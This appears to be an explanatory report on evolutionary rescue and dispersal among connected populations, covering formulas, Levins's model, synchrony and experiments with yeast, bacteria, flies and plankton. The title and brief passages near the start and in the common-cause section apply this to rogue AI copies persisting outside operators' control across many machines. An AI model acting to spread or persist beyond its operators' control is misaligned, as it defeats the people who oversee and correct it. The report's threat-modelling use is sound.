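# Dispersal Between Connected Populations and Evolutionary Rescue, in Biology and Among Rogue AI Copies

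## What evolutionary rescue is, and what dividing a population changes

Evolutionary rescue occurs when genetic adaptation saves a population that would otherwise have died out. It begins with a change in conditions, such as a new poison, a disease or a warmer climate, so severe that the population can no longer replace itself and shrinks with each generation. If an inherited variant that can grow in the new conditions spreads before the population dies out, the population recovers. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, credit the term to the biologists Gomulkiewicz and Holt, who published their model in 1995. Doctors and farmers know the process as resistance. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, argue that conservationists and doctors are working on the same problem, although conservationists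 hope a threatened species will adapt and doctors fear that an infection will.

Crickets in Hawaii are one of the better natural examples of evolutionary rescue. A parasitic fly locates males by their mating call and kills them, and *Evolutionary Rescue* (Bell, 2017) describes infested populations as at risk of extinction. Within 20 generations, a defective version of one gene had spread. It gave males wings like those of females, which made them resistant to the fly.

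Most species occupy separate sites with some movement between them, and that movement can help or harm a population that has to adapt quickly. Rogue AI copies are running instances of an AI system that act and maintain themselves outside their operators' control. They might be harder to eliminate for the same reasons if they were spread over many machines, companies and countries, but judging this requires knowing what the biology has established and under which conditions.

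### The race between decline and adaptation

Biologists call the original type the wild type and the variant that can grow in the new conditions the rescue mutant. After the change, each wild-type individual leaves an average of 1 − r surviving offspring, and each rescue mutant leaves 1 + z. If r = 0.1, the wild type shrinks by 10% each generation, and if z = 0.02, the number of mutants grows by 2%.

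Evolutionary rescue needs a type that more than replaces itself, not just one that does better than its neighbours. If the wild type leaves 0.9 offspring and a variant leaves 0.95, natural selection favours the variant, but the population still dies out, only later. Bell distinguishes relative fitness, which determines which type spreads, from absolute fitness, which determines whether anything survives.

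Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, describe adaptation under these conditions as a race against extinction. The size of a rescued population follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the wild type declines and recovering as the mutants multiply. In one case they simulated, the population starts with 10,000 individuals and a single mutant. The wild type shrinks by 1% a generation, and the mutant's line grows by 1%. A naive calculation puts the bottom of the U at generation 460, with 200 individuals left, while their corrected formula puts it near generation 265, with about 1,400 left. The correction is needed because most single mutants leave no lasting line, and the lines that last are mostly those that happened to multiply unusually fast in their first few generations.

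How likely is rescue in the first place? Take one undivided population of size K, and suppose that the rescue mutant does not yet exist when conditions change, so that rescue has to come from a new mutation. Let u be the mutation rate, the share of wild-type offspring that turn into rescue mutants. The wild type numbers K, then K(1 − r), then K(1 − r)², and so on; these add up to K/r individuals before the type is gone, and they produce about uK/r mutants. A mutant that leaves 1.02 offspring on average can easily leave none, and the chance that it founds a lasting line is only about 2z. The expected number of successful mutants is therefore 2zuK/r. Since each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none succeeds is exp(−2zuK/r), and the probability of rescue is

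P ≈ 1 − exp(−2zuK/r)

*Evolutionary Rescue in Structured Populations* (Uecker, Otto and Hermisson, 2014) derives the same expression in different notation. It uses s for the advantage called z here, and z for a lower bound on the mutant's fitness in crowded conditions. Orr and Unckless also use s for the mutant's advantage, but they measure it relative to the declining wild type, so their s equals z + r.

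Suppose uK = 1, so that the population at full size produces one rescue mutant per generation, and let z = 0.02 and r = 0.1. The declining wild type then produces ten mutants in all, each with a 4% chance of rescuing the population. The expected number of successes is 0.4, and the probability of rescue is about 33%. Doubling the population or halving the rate of decline raises this to 55%. The probability depends strongly on r: at r = 0.01 rescue is close to certain (98%), and at r = 0.5 it drops to 8%. Chevin and Bridle emphasize that new mutations can rescue a population only within a fairly narrow range of stress, because a population under milder stress survives without evolving and one under harsher stress dies out whatever mutations might have arisen.

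The product uK varies far more than the other quantities. Alexander and colleagues give a mutation rate for HIV of 3 in 100,000 per genetic letter per replication, so in an untreated patient any given single-letter change arises many times a day. For plants and animals the rate is roughly one in a hundred million. With z and r as before, a population of 1,000 animals that needed one particular single-letter change would have about a four-in-a-million chance of rescue. Small animal populations depend instead on traits that many genes influence and on sexual reproduction, which reshuffles existing variants, and the formula leaves out both.

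Rescue mutants may also be present already, as part of the standing variation. They are usually rare because the mutation carries a disadvantage, s, in the old conditions, where a mutant leaves 1 − s offspring for each one that a wild-type individual leaves. Uecker and colleagues give the probability of rescue by this route, in this report's notation, as P ≈ 1 − (1 + z/s)^(−2uK). With uK = 1, z = 0.02 and s = 0.1, this is 31%, and the two routes together give about 53%. The formula does not include the rate of decline because these mutants already exist when the decline begins. Comparing the two routes, Orr and Unckless find that standing variation is the more likely source of rescue when s is smaller than the wild type's rate of decline, and new mutation is more likely when s is larger.

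All this holds for a sudden change, a single gene, a small z and mutants that do not suffer from crowding. Uecker and colleagues found that if crowding does hold mutants back, a faster collapse of the wild type can even help them. Laboratory experiments support the dependence of rescue on numbers and diversity. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that bacterial populations survived an otherwise lethal antibiotic more often when they were larger, or when they were founded with more genetic diversity at the same size.

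### Surviving by other means

A population can also survive a harmful change without adapting genetically. Its members may leave for a better habitat. They may also adjust their bodies or behaviour within a lifetime, which biologists call plasticity. Alexander and colleagues point out that these responses can occur alongside genetic change, so survival alone is poor evidence of evolutionary rescue.

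The effects of immigration are harder to distinguish from those of adaptation. A patch is the place that one local population occupies, and a metapopulation is a set of local populations linked by movement. A patch that sustains itself and exports individuals is a source, while one that persists only through immigration is a sink. Demographic rescue occurs when immigrants keep a failing local population going by adding to its numbers, which needs no adaptation.

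*Transient local adaptation and source–sink dynamics in experimental populations* reports a mite experiment that involved both immigration and adaptation. The mites could not establish themselves on pepper plants alone, but they could when cucumber plants were interspersed, because populations on the cucumber grew fast and kept supplying immigrants. After four months, mites from the pepper plants were also 44% more fecund on pepper than mites from the neighbouring cucumber, a sign of adaptation to the harder host. That difference had vanished after six months. Seeing living mites on pepper would not have been enough to tell which process kept them there.

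Whiteley et al. (2015) define genetic rescue as a rise in a population's fitness greater than the immigrants' numbers can explain. Typically, the population is small and inbred, and immigrants mask or replace harmful variants that have accumulated in it. Unlike evolutionary rescue, genetic rescue doesn't require a lethal change in the environment. The term is used loosely, though. *Ecological and Evolutionary Implications of Microbial Dispersal* applies it to microbes that adapt to a stressor, which is evolutionary rescue as defined here.

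*Three types of rescue can avert extinction in a changing environment* compares the three types in 244 laboratory populations of flour beetles. Adding many immigrants lowered the risk of extinction. Adding just a few genetically distinct immigrants also lowered the risk, and it sharply raised fitness and population size, which is hard to explain by the number of beetles added.

A population has undergone evolutionary rescue if it adapted and would otherwise have gone extinct. No one can rerun the Hawaiian crickets' history without the altered wing to test this, but laboratory experiments can come close. In *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load*, researchers put small beetle populations, founded with 10 or 40 individuals, into new environments. They let some populations evolve. In the others, they replaced every beetle each generation with one from a large population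 kept in the ancestral environment, which preserved the numbers but prevented adaptation from building up. The evolving populations went extinct less often and were larger for four or five generations, but then their performance declined. Mixing the surviving populations restored it, which suggests that harmful variants had become common by chance in such small groups, and that the populations needed something like genetic rescue as well as adaptation.

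### What division changes, and what movement adds

Dividing a population into patches does not by itself change the odds given by the formula. Uecker and colleagues study a metapopulation in which a fraction m of all offspring (the migration rate) leaves its patch each generation, enters a common pool and settles at random across the patches. The patches deteriorate one after another, θ generations apart. Until the last one deteriorates, intact patches act as sources of wild type and deteriorated patches as sinks.

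If nobody migrates (m = 0), or if all patches deteriorate at once (θ = 0), the probability of rescue equals that of a single undivided population of the same total size. For example, if we divide the population from the worked example, which has a 33% chance of rescue, into ten equal, isolated patches, each has a tenth of the individuals and expects 0.04 successful mutants, so its own chance of rescue is just under 4%. The chance that at least one of the ten survives is again 33%.

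That equality depends on counting the whole population as rescued if a single patch survives, as Uecker and colleagues do when there is no migration. The chance that a particular patch survives is one in twenty-five, and the chance that the species recovers across its old range is lower. In *Limited evolutionary rescue of locally adapted populations facing climate change*, Schiffers, Bourne and colleagues (2013) draw attention to this kind of partial rescue, in which the population persists but its range shrinks.

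Any benefit or harm from connection must therefore come from movement between patches that fail at different times. Movement between patches, called dispersal, can bring more individuals, which keep a sink occupied and in which a mutation could arise. It can also bring variants, including rescue mutants that arose elsewhere. But emigration also carries rescue mutants into places where they are at a disadvantage, so whether more dispersal raises or lowers the chance of rescue depends on the rate.

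Immigrants usually bring new variants as well as adding to a population's numbers. *Trophic structure modulates community rescue following acidification*, a study of plankton in experimental ponds, describes the expectation that immigrants from slightly less stressful ponds should already be partly resistant and should also make the receiving population larger. If connected populations then outlive isolated ones, either effect could be responsible. While immigrants keep coming, a patch may look rescued when they are only replacing the individuals that die.

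One remedy is to stop dispersal before the lethal test, so that any recovery has to start from the individuals already in the patch. This removes demographic rescue during the test but not the larger starting numbers that earlier immigrants gave a patch. By the formula, a patch that starts the test with twice as many individuals has more chances of a new mutation. To isolate the effect of variants, an experimenter would also have to equalise the starting numbers, or vary population size and migration separately. Lewis (2024), in *Tests of evolutionary and genetic rescue using flour beetles*, varied them separately, comparing beetle populations of 100 and of about 10,000 at 38°C, and the large ones with and without migration at a rate of 0.1.

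### Rescued, or replaced?

Suppose a patch deteriorates and its wild type dies out. Some generations later, resistant migrants arrive and repopulate the patch.

For the patch, this is replacement, because its own population died out without adapting. For the metapopulation, it may well be evolutionary rescue if every other patch was going to deteriorate too, because then nothing would have survived without the resistant variant. If the other patches were never in danger, the metapopulation didn't need rescue and has only regained a patch it had lost.

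If the migrants had come a little earlier, while a dozen doomed wild-type individuals were still alive, the patch would have counted as rescued, because Bell counts a sink as rescued when the immigrants include types that can grow there. This distinction matters little in asexual organisms, since the dozen leave no lasting descendants either way. It matters more in sexual species, because the residents can mate with the newcomers, and the residents' genes, other than those that doomed them, may survive in the offspring.

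Drug treatment raises the same difficulty without any migration. Bell reports an interpretation in which a strong dose kills every susceptible bacterium at once and the resistant ones already present expand into the space. On that view, the process is an ecological release from competition, not evolution by natural selection. Yet he also accepts the standard laboratory test as a direct demonstration of rescue, and in that test an abrupt, severe stress leaves only the already resistant cells to regrow. These cases are hard to distinguish firmly. If rescue means survival that depended on a change in the population's genetic make-up, both qualify, although "adapting" then means little more than already having resistant individuals. A model that tracks only whether each patch is occupied or empty cannot separate rescue from replacement, because it does not record the occupants' type.

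## How migrants refill failing patches, and when patches fail together

In 1969, the ecologist Richard Levins published the best-known model of occupied and empty patches, which is also one of the simplest. It includes no mutants and no lethal change in conditions, so a population persists in it only through movement between patches.

### Replacing populations that die out

Let p be the share of patches that hold a population. Emigrants from each occupied patch would found c new populations a year if every other patch were empty. Some of them reach patches that already have occupants, so only a share 1 − p of these attempts counts. Each local population also dies out at a rate e per year. The occupied share then changes at the rate

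dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

Gains equal losses when p = 1 − e/c. With c = 0.5 and e = 0.2, 60% of the patches have a population. Every year, populations die out in about 12% of all patches and migrants refill another 12%. A local population lasts five years on average, but the metapopulation can last indefinitely.

Now suppose that fences make it harder to move between patches but leave the patches unharmed. This is fragmentation without habitat loss, so e stays at 0.2 while c falls. At c = 0.25, only 20% of patches keep a population. Below c = 0.2, the average local population founds fewer than one new population before it dies out, so the metapopulation eventually dies out too, even though all the habitat remains. The ratio c/e must exceed one for the metapopulation to persist, much as absolute fitness must for a population of individuals.

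The network can die out slowly. If c drops to 0.15 when 60% of the patches have a population, about 10% still have one after 20 years and 2% after 50. A survey could therefore find living populations decades after the network lost the connections it needed to persist.

### Topping up populations before they die out

James Brown and Astrid Kodric-Brown argued in 1977 that migrants reaching an occupied patch matter because they add to small populations that might otherwise disappear. They called this the rescue effect, which is demographic rescue expressed as a lower extinction rate. Levins's model leaves it out, since migrants in that model make no difference to a patch that is already occupied.

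One simple way to add the rescue effect to the model is to replace e with e(1 − ap), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly immigration protects a population. The equilibrium becomes (c − e)/(c − ae). If a = 0.5 and the other values are as before, occupancy rises from 60% to 75%. The metapopulation still needs c to exceed e to persist, because when few patches have a population, there are few emigrants to protect the others. In this version, the rescue effect therefore raises occupancy in a metapopulation above this threshold but cannot save one below it.

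In *Effects of Connectivity and Recurrent Local Disturbances on Community Structure*, Altermatt, Bieger and colleagues (2011) observed migrants replenishing damaged populations in the laboratory. They set up 24 pairs of bottles, each with seven species of protozoa and one rotifer, a microscopic animal. In 16 of the pairs, they replaced 99% of one bottle's contents with sterile medium 11 times over 43 days. The tube between the bottles was open in half of these pairs and clamped in the other half. In the disturbed bottles, four species were about 1.5 to 25 times as dense when the tube was open as when it was clamped.

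The undisturbed bottles that supplied these migrants showed no detectable drop in density, although the statistical test would have missed a drop of less than about 30%. Altermatt and colleagues infer that relatively few individuals crossed and that most of the refilling came from their reproduction. Connecting the bottles did not significantly change the number of species that survived. The experiment is therefore good evidence that immigration restores population sizes, but weaker evidence that it prevents extinction.

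In *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts*, laboratory metapopulations of springtails, tiny soil animals vulnerable to drought, persisted less well when droughts were more severe or hit more patches. Better corridors between patches reduced both effects.

Migrants may die on the way or settle where nothing can live. Levins's equation and experiments with two bottles joined by a short tube largely leave out these losses. Tao, Hastings and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape fragmentation overturns classical metapopulation thinking*, simulated individuals on irregular maps. Where habitat covered the whole map, species that moved only short distances died out fastest, probably because their members crowded one another. Where habitat covered only 10–13% of the map in scattered pieces, species that travelled long distances died out faster, because so many migrants landed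 outside the habitat.

Tao and colleagues' "fragmentation" removes habitat as well as connections, so comparing these maps does not isolate the effect of lost connections. When they gathered the scattered pieces into a single block of the same total area, the metapopulation often lasted much longer.

### Ten patches and one cause

Migrants can refill a patch only if another patch still has a population. If all populations crashed at once, there would be no source for recolonisation, as Fox (2019) notes in a conference abstract. Levins's equation leaves out this risk because it treats each extinction as independent of the others.

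Suppose ten patches each have a one-half chance of failing in a bad year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If a single cause decides the fate of all ten, that chance is one-half. The average number of failures is five in both cases, so it doesn't measure the risk of losing all ten.

Most real cases lie between these two, but even a small shared risk can account for most of the chance of losing every patch. Suppose a single event destroys all ten patches in 5% of trials, and in the remaining trials they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each patch's overall risk at one half. The chance of losing everything is then about 5%, roughly fifty times what it would be if all failures were independent. Adding ten more patches would reduce the fully independent risk to about one in a million, but would leave the 5% almost unchanged.

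In a common-cause failure, several patches fail together for the same reason. The cause can be outside the populations, such as a regional drought, or a weakness that all the occupants share, as copies of one AI system might. When shared weather makes distant populations rise and fall together, ecologists call this the Moran effect.

*Both local stability and dispersal contribute to metacommunity sensitivity* reports simulations in which sites became habitable either all at once or at different times. When the timing was staggered, species persisted less well at individual sites but better across the region, particularly at high dispersal.

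### How movement brings patches into step

Migration can also destroy the patches' independence. One prey population may be near its peak while another is near its low point. If the same share of each migrates to the other patch, more individuals leave the crowded patch than enter it, and the two population sizes move closer together. Repeated exchanges can then synchronize the cycles, so that both patches reach their low points at the same time.

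Fox, Legault and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear Effect of Dispersal Rate on Spatial Synchrony of Predator-Prey Cycles*, measured how much movement it takes to synchronize two populations. They used 55 pairs of bottles containing a single-celled predator and its single-celled prey. They added the predator to the second bottle of each pair only after it had driven down the prey in the first, so that the cycles started out of step. They then swapped 0 to 12.5% of the medium between the bottles every weekday for 72 days. They also gave the two bottles unrelated sequences of warm and cool days to make synchrony harder to reach.

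Without exchange, the correlation between the two prey populations was close to zero on average. Swapping 0.5% at a time raised it noticeably, and at 2.5% some pairs had correlations above 0.7. The best-fitting curve rises steeply and then levels off, reaching half of its maximum at an exchange of about 1.3%, with an uncertainty range of 0.1% to 8.5%. Pairs with the same exchange rate often behaved quite differently. At 2.5%, one pair synchronized quickly and then lost synchrony, while another never synchronized.

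These results do not establish that synchrony causes extinction. Predator or prey died out early in 13 of the 55 pairs, but these losses were unrelated to the exchange rate and came too soon for synchrony to have caused them.

Evidence from fruit flies links synchrony between populations to instability in the metapopulation as a whole. In *Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations with low migration rates* (Dey and Joshi, 2006), low migration put neighbouring populations out of step and stabilised the metapopulation, even though it made the individual populations less stable. High migration brought the populations into step and destabilised the metapopulation. Dey (2007), in *Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of the Dynamics and Stability of Single Populations*, gives the low rate as 10% per generation and the high rate as 30%.

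A population can stay steady overall while its patches fluctuate, as long as they fluctuate out of step. Suppose two vials alternate between 20 and 100 flies. If one is high whenever the other is low, the total is always 120. If they rise and fall together, the total swings between 40 and 200, and a run of bad luck at the low point could wipe out both. *Stabilizing Spatially-Structured Populations through Adaptive Limiter Control* also explains stability by booms in some patches offsetting crashes in others, and puts the change to synchrony at a migration rate of about 20%. That is far above the few per cent that could synchronise the protists, so a rate that is safe for one species may not be safe for another.

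Ecologists disagree about what caused the asynchrony in the flies. Ranta and Kaitala found it unexpected and suggested, based on two-patch simulations, that chance events had produced it. Dey and Joshi replied in *Response to comment on "Stability via asynchrony in Drosophila metapopulations with low migration rates"* (2006) that chance could just as well have produced synchrony in such a model, and they extended the simulations to nine patches to match their experiment more closely. The disagreement does not affect the measured difference between low and high migration.

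Dey and Joshi (2007), in *Local Perturbations Do Not Affect Stability of Laboratory Fruitfly Metapopulations*, tested whether adding flies to one patch would steady a whole group of connected patches. They used eight rings of nine vials, in which 30% of the flies moved to neighbouring vials each generation. In four of the rings, they added eight females to the same vial in each of 21 generations. That vial's population became steadier, but the population of the ring as a whole did not.

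The restocked rings seemed to have fewer extinctions than the others, 39 against 69, when Dey and Joshi counted empty vials after migration. They dismiss the difference as an artefact, because the restocked vial and its two neighbours received flies from outside every generation and so could never be empty at that point. When they instead counted vials without a breeding pair before migration, the two groups did not differ.

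### From synchrony to extinction

The most direct experimental evidence linking synchrony to extinction comes from Fox and colleagues (2017), *Population extinctions can increase metapopulation persistence*. They again used single-celled predators and prey, and set dispersal high enough that all the populations died out together. When they wiped out some of the populations themselves, the metapopulation lasted longer. They named this the spatial hydra effect, after the mythical beast that grew two heads for each one it lost.

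The wiped-out patches start their cycles again when migrants return, which keeps them out of sync with the rest. *The three regimes of spatial recovery* explains why the treatment helps only when dispersal is intermediate. If dispersal is so strong that patches synchronise almost at once, the experimenter would have to destroy populations so often that doing so would wipe out the whole metapopulation. If dispersal is much weaker, random births and deaths already make synchrony unlikely.

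In the many-species model of *Complex interactions can create persistent fluctuations in high-diversity ecosystems*, strong migration synchronises the patches and quickly removes the insurance they give one another. In the same model, differences between patches of a few per cent, either in how species interact or in how many individuals a patch can support, are enough to preserve that insurance. *Predators Reduce Extinction Risk in Noisy Metapopulations* reports that adding a second host for the same parasitic enemy in a laboratory system made neighbouring populations less synchronised, which makes empty patches easier to recolonise.

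Natural selection may not favour the dispersal rate at which a metapopulation lasts longest. In *Unintended consequences*, Messinger (2014) simulated predators and prey living in patches and varied how often local populations went extinct. Frequent extinction favours individuals that disperse, because they can colonise the empty patches. Without synchrony between patches, selection favoured the rate at which the metapopulation lasted longest. When dispersal synchronised the patches and local extinction was frequent, the metapopulation lasted longest at a lower rate than selection favoured. When environmental fluctuations also synchronised the patches, persistence fell towards zero at every dispersal rate as local extinction became more common.

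### Restocked yeast and contaminated tanks

Two experiments from 2025 test whether connection protects whole communities from a continuing threat. The first, *Dispersal promotes stability and persistence of exploited yeast mutualisms* (Liu and Vidal, 2025), used engineered yeast strains that depend on one another for nutrients. Four strains released adenine but could not make lysine, and four others released lysine but could not make adenine. The threat was a cheating strain that consumed lysine and released nothing in return. If it displaced all four adenine producers, the lysine producers starved and the community collapsed.

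Half of the 168 communities contained the cheat, and half of those, 42, could receive migrants. Each week Liu and Vidal checked the strains, and when one was close to vanishing from a community, they restocked it from another community where it was growing strongly. They did this 653 times over the eight-week experiment. The cells came from samples they had grown separately, so the donor communities lost almost nothing.

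All 42 exploited communities with dispersal survived. Of the 42 isolated ones, 25% survived according to the paper's discussion, while 80% collapsed according to its results section. The two figures disagree slightly, but dispersal made a large difference by either. Dispersal also protected communities without a cheat. None of the connected ones lost a strain, whereas only 25% of the isolated ones kept all their adenine producers and 45% kept all their lysine producers.

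Liu and Vidal did not see the populations synchronize, and they suggest that dispersal was too low to cause it. Their restocking rule also depended on asynchrony, because a failing strain could be replaced only while it was thriving somewhere else.

The experiment is strong evidence for demographic rescue by a well-informed helper, though Liu and Vidal accept that they cannot separate dispersal from selective restocking. Adaptation may also have contributed, since restocked strains recovered about nine times as often in communities with the cheat as in those without it. Liu and Vidal suggest that strains living alongside the cheat may have evolved to compete better, or that the cheat may have thinned out the other strains and left more room for recovery. They did not measure adaptation, and they never stopped restocking to test whether the surviving communities could now resist the cheat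 unaided.

In the second experiment, the threat was fipronil, a common insecticide. In *Keystone communities can rescue aquatic metacommunities influenced by pesticide contamination*, Vieira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) filled 27 outdoor tanks with 400 litres of water and plankton, and grouped them into nine sets of three. They left three sets clean, contaminated every tank in another three sets, and contaminated two of the three tanks in each remaining set. The dose was 2 micrograms per litre, applied twice in 25 days. Three times, they took 1% of the water from each tank in a set, mixed it and returned it, which moved animals between the tanks.

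A clean tank helped copepods, a group of small crustaceans, but only across the set as a whole. Sets with one clean tank lost no more copepod species than uncontaminated sets did, while fully contaminated sets lost more. For copepods and water fleas combined, however, final diversity was as low in the partly contaminated sets as in the fully contaminated ones. A clean neighbour also did not measurably change the densities of individual species in the contaminated tanks.

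Even the copepod result could have arisen without successful migration. A clean tank keeps its own species, which count towards the set's diversity whether or not they reach the other two tanks. Every set had dispersal, so there was no isolated group for comparison. The better evidence for migration is that species composition changed similarly over time in the contaminated tanks and their clean neighbours, but this evidence is modest because there were only three sets per treatment.

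The case for evolutionary rescue is even weaker. Vieira and colleagues chose a dose that a pilot experiment had shown would not cause widespread extinctions, so most populations were not bound to die out. The experiment lasted only two or three copepod generations and perhaps three to six water flea generations, and nobody tested whether the survivors or their offspring had become more resistant to fipronil.

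## What experiments on connected populations have found

When Liu and Vidal restocked failing yeast strains, the migrants kept communities alive whether or not anything adapted. To learn whether movement also helps populations adapt, researchers usually run two-phase experiments. In the first phase, populations live for many generations under a stress that most can survive, and researchers move individuals between some populations while isolating others. In the second, every population receives a dose that would have killed its ancestors. Stopping all movement before the second phase rules out demographic rescue during the test.

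### Yeast on a salt gradient

Andrew Gonzalez and Graham Bell, biologists at McGill University, ran an early experiment of this kind with baker's yeast, described in *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment* (2011). They used the central 60 wells of a laboratory plate to represent a species' range, with no salt at the western end and rising concentrations towards the east. Every well started with genetically identical yeast, so salt tolerance had to come from new mutations.

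Gonzalez and Bell kept the salt at its starting level on a third of the plates, raised it slowly on another third, and raised it fast on the rest. They combined each treatment with three kinds of dispersal: none, local (movement only to neighbouring wells) and global (movement through a pool shared by all the wells). Each of the nine combinations had four plates, for a total of 36 plates and 2,160 populations. A robot handled the populations around the clock for several months, according to McGill University's *Evolution to the rescue* (2011).

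The yeast adapted best when the salt rose slowly and the cells moved locally. Some populations came to tolerate concentrations that would have wiped out their ancestor. When Gonzalez and Bell then made the conditions abruptly and severely worse, populations recovered more often if they belonged to a connected range that had already been through rising salt. McGill University emphasizes earlier contact with populations that had experienced the change, and says that the yeast could adapt within 50 to 100 generations. In *Limited evolutionary rescue*, Schiffers and colleagues cite the experiment as support for the theory that dispersal helps by spreading new beneficial variants across a species' range.

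O'Connor, Fugère and Gonzalez (2020), in *Evolutionary Rescue Is Mediated by the History of Selection and Dispersal*, attribute the advantage of local over global dispersal to where the immigrants come from. For example, in a row of four wells with no salt in the first and the most in the fourth, local dispersal brings immigrants to the fourth well from the third, where natural selection has already favoured some salt tolerance. With global dispersal, all four wells contribute equally to the pool, so a quarter of what the fourth well receives comes from the salt-free well, where tolerance brings no benefit and may be a disadvantage. Those unadapted cells use up nutrients and dilute the tolerant ones, an effect biologists call swamping. Global dispersal does have the advantage that a tolerant mutant can reach any well in a single step.

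Gonzalez and Bell were surprised by how often the yeast adapted at the salty edge of the range. Populations there were small, so the formula for rescue by new mutation predicts little adaptation. One possible reason is that high salt gives a tolerant mutant a larger advantage over the cells around it, which partly makes up for the small numbers. In the connected ranges, the edge wells may also have received cells that were already partly tolerant from neighbouring wells.

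When cells move between the wells of a plate, a mutant that arises once can save the populations in many wells, so the 60 wells are not independent tests. The independent units are the plates, and each combination of treatments had four. Comparing the dispersal treatments also does not separate the effect of adding individuals from the effect of adding genetic variants.

Earlier exposure to stress does not always help, either. In *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, Gonzalez and Bell later compared baker's yeast with a close relative, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. After exposure to higher salt concentrations, rescue was more frequent in baker's yeast but less frequent in its relative. A connection to a stressed neighbour can therefore help only if the stress has left that neighbour with more tolerant cells to disperse.

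### Faster recovery with the same final result

O'Connor and colleagues repeated the two-phase design with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the antibiotic streptomycin. They set up 24 groups of four wells. In 12 of the groups, the four wells contained 0, 100, 200 and 400 micrograms of streptomycin per millilitre. The other 12 groups were controls with no antibiotic. In each set of 12, four groups had no dispersal, four had local dispersal and four had global dispersal.

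All the bacteria descended from a single cell line, but this species diversifies within days, with some cells staying in the liquid and others forming a film on its surface, for example. O'Connor and colleagues identified nine types by colony appearance and treated them as stand-ins for different species. They therefore call each group of wells a metacommunity (a set of communities linked by dispersal) rather than a metapopulation.

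Every day for a week, the researchers moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium, and in the connected groups they took another 1% for dispersal. In local dispersal, cells moved one step up the antibiotic gradient and never down. This favours adaptation more than a two-way exchange between neighbours would, because a well's immigrants come only from the next milder well.

A dispersal rate of 1% sounds low, but each daily transfer left nearly all of the old culture behind. By the volumes in the paper, a new well received 2 microlitres from its own predecessor and, if it took in migrants, another 2 microlitres of those. Immigrants would then have made up about half of the founders under local dispersal. Under global dispersal they would have made up about three-eighths, because a quarter of the shared pool came from the receiving well itself. (These shares are by volume, and would be higher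 where the immigrants came from denser cultures.)

In the second phase, O'Connor and colleagues stopped all dispersal and moved every community to 500 micrograms of streptomycin per millilitre. The ancestral bacteria had shown no growth within 24 hours at 400 micrograms per millilitre or more. Before the move, the researchers diluted all the communities to the same density, so differences in recovery had to come from the kinds of cells in each community rather than the number.

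After one day at the lethal dose, the communities that had never been exposed to the antibiotic had fallen to about a fifth of their earlier density. Those previously exposed to at least 100 micrograms were two to three times as dense as the unexposed ones. High past doses helped less if the community had been isolated, probably because of one type of cell that forms smooth, translucent colonies and grew relatively well under the antibiotic. In the wells with 400 micrograms, this type had become common only where there was dispersal. Communities with more of it were denser after the first day at the lethal dose, while the number of different types made no detectable difference.

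Communities recovered quickly only if they had both this type and a history of exposure to streptomycin. Some connected control communities contained plenty of this type but still collapsed, because its cells had never been under selection by the drug.

The isolated communities then caught up, and by the end of the second phase all the communities had recovered to similar densities and diversity, whatever their history. Local and global dispersal did not differ detectably in their effect on recovery at any point.

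Even the isolated communities with no earlier exposure recovered, so there were no failures for dispersal to prevent. The experiment shows that dispersal can make rescue faster, but not whether it makes rescue more likely, and the paper's concluding statement that dispersal "fosters evolutionary rescue" should be read as a claim about speed. It's also unclear how lethal the dose was over several days, because the test on the ancestral bacteria lasted only 24 hours, and the unexposed communities also did badly in their first 24 hours before recovering. O'Connor and colleagues say they would need further analyses to separate genetic change from plasticity.

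### From soil microbes to acidified ponds

Dispersal did affect how often communities recovered in an earlier experiment with soil microbes. Low-Décarie, Kolber and colleagues (2015), in *Community rescue in experimental metacommunities*, studied communities that contained many kinds of microbe from the outset. The summary accompanying the data (Low-Décarie, 2016) describes a landscape where the herbicide Dalapon and glucose, the microbes' food, varied along crossed gradients, so communities faced different combinations of the two. Some communities were isolated, and others exchanged microbes.

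Low-Décarie reports that rescue after an abrupt, lethal dose was most frequent in communities that had both lived with milder doses and been connected to others. Larger communities and those that started with more diversity also adapted better. Some of the microbes that recovered were common throughout, while others started rare and came to dominate.

This is better evidence than the streptomycin experiment that connection can decide whether communities recover, but it is harder to say what recovered. *Trophic structure modulates community rescue following acidification*, by several of the same researchers, notes that such laboratory experiments estimate total biomass from the cloudiness of the liquid. A culture can become cloudy again because its species adapt, or because a species that was already resistant replaces the rest. The paper describes the extreme case, in which every original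 species dies and resistant immigrants restore the original productivity, and raises the question of in what sense anything was rescued. The distinction between rescue and replacement therefore applies to species as well as to genetic variants.

Bell and his colleagues ran the pond experiment to find out whether the laboratory results hold on a larger scale and with predators present. They filled 96 outdoor tanks, each holding about 1,000 litres, with water and plankton from a Quebec lake and arranged them in groups of four. For seven weeks they kept the tanks at four levels of acidity, from the lake's pH of 8.5 down to pH 4. They then acidified all of them to pH 3, which is ten times as acidic as pH 4.

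Some groups had no dispersal. In others, the researchers pooled 1% of the water from each tank and shared it out, or moved 1% from each tank to the next more acidic one. Half of the groups contained all four acidity levels. The other half, a control that the smaller experiments lacked, had the same acidity in all four tanks. If dispersal helps by carrying partly adapted organisms to harsher places, it should help only in the groups with different acidities. If it also helped in the uniform groups, there would have to be a more general cause, such as a larger effective population size.

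The researchers found no consistent effect of dispersal, although they had "confidently expected" one. Acidification to pH 3 removed about 98% of the phytoplankton (microscopic algae and similar organisms). The phytoplankton then increased about twentyfold, and by the end of the experiment their density in all the other tanks was comparable to that in four control tanks that had not undergone the final acidification. Previous exposure to pH 4 made the initial collapse less severe but was not necessary for recovery.

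The small crustaceans that eat phytoplankton died out in all the tanks at pH 3 and never recovered. The researchers think this release from predation allowed even the phytoplankton with little earlier exposure to come back. They also suggest that predators could explain why dispersal had no visible effect. Incoming water brings partly adapted phytoplankton but also the animals that eat them, and the two effects might cancel out.

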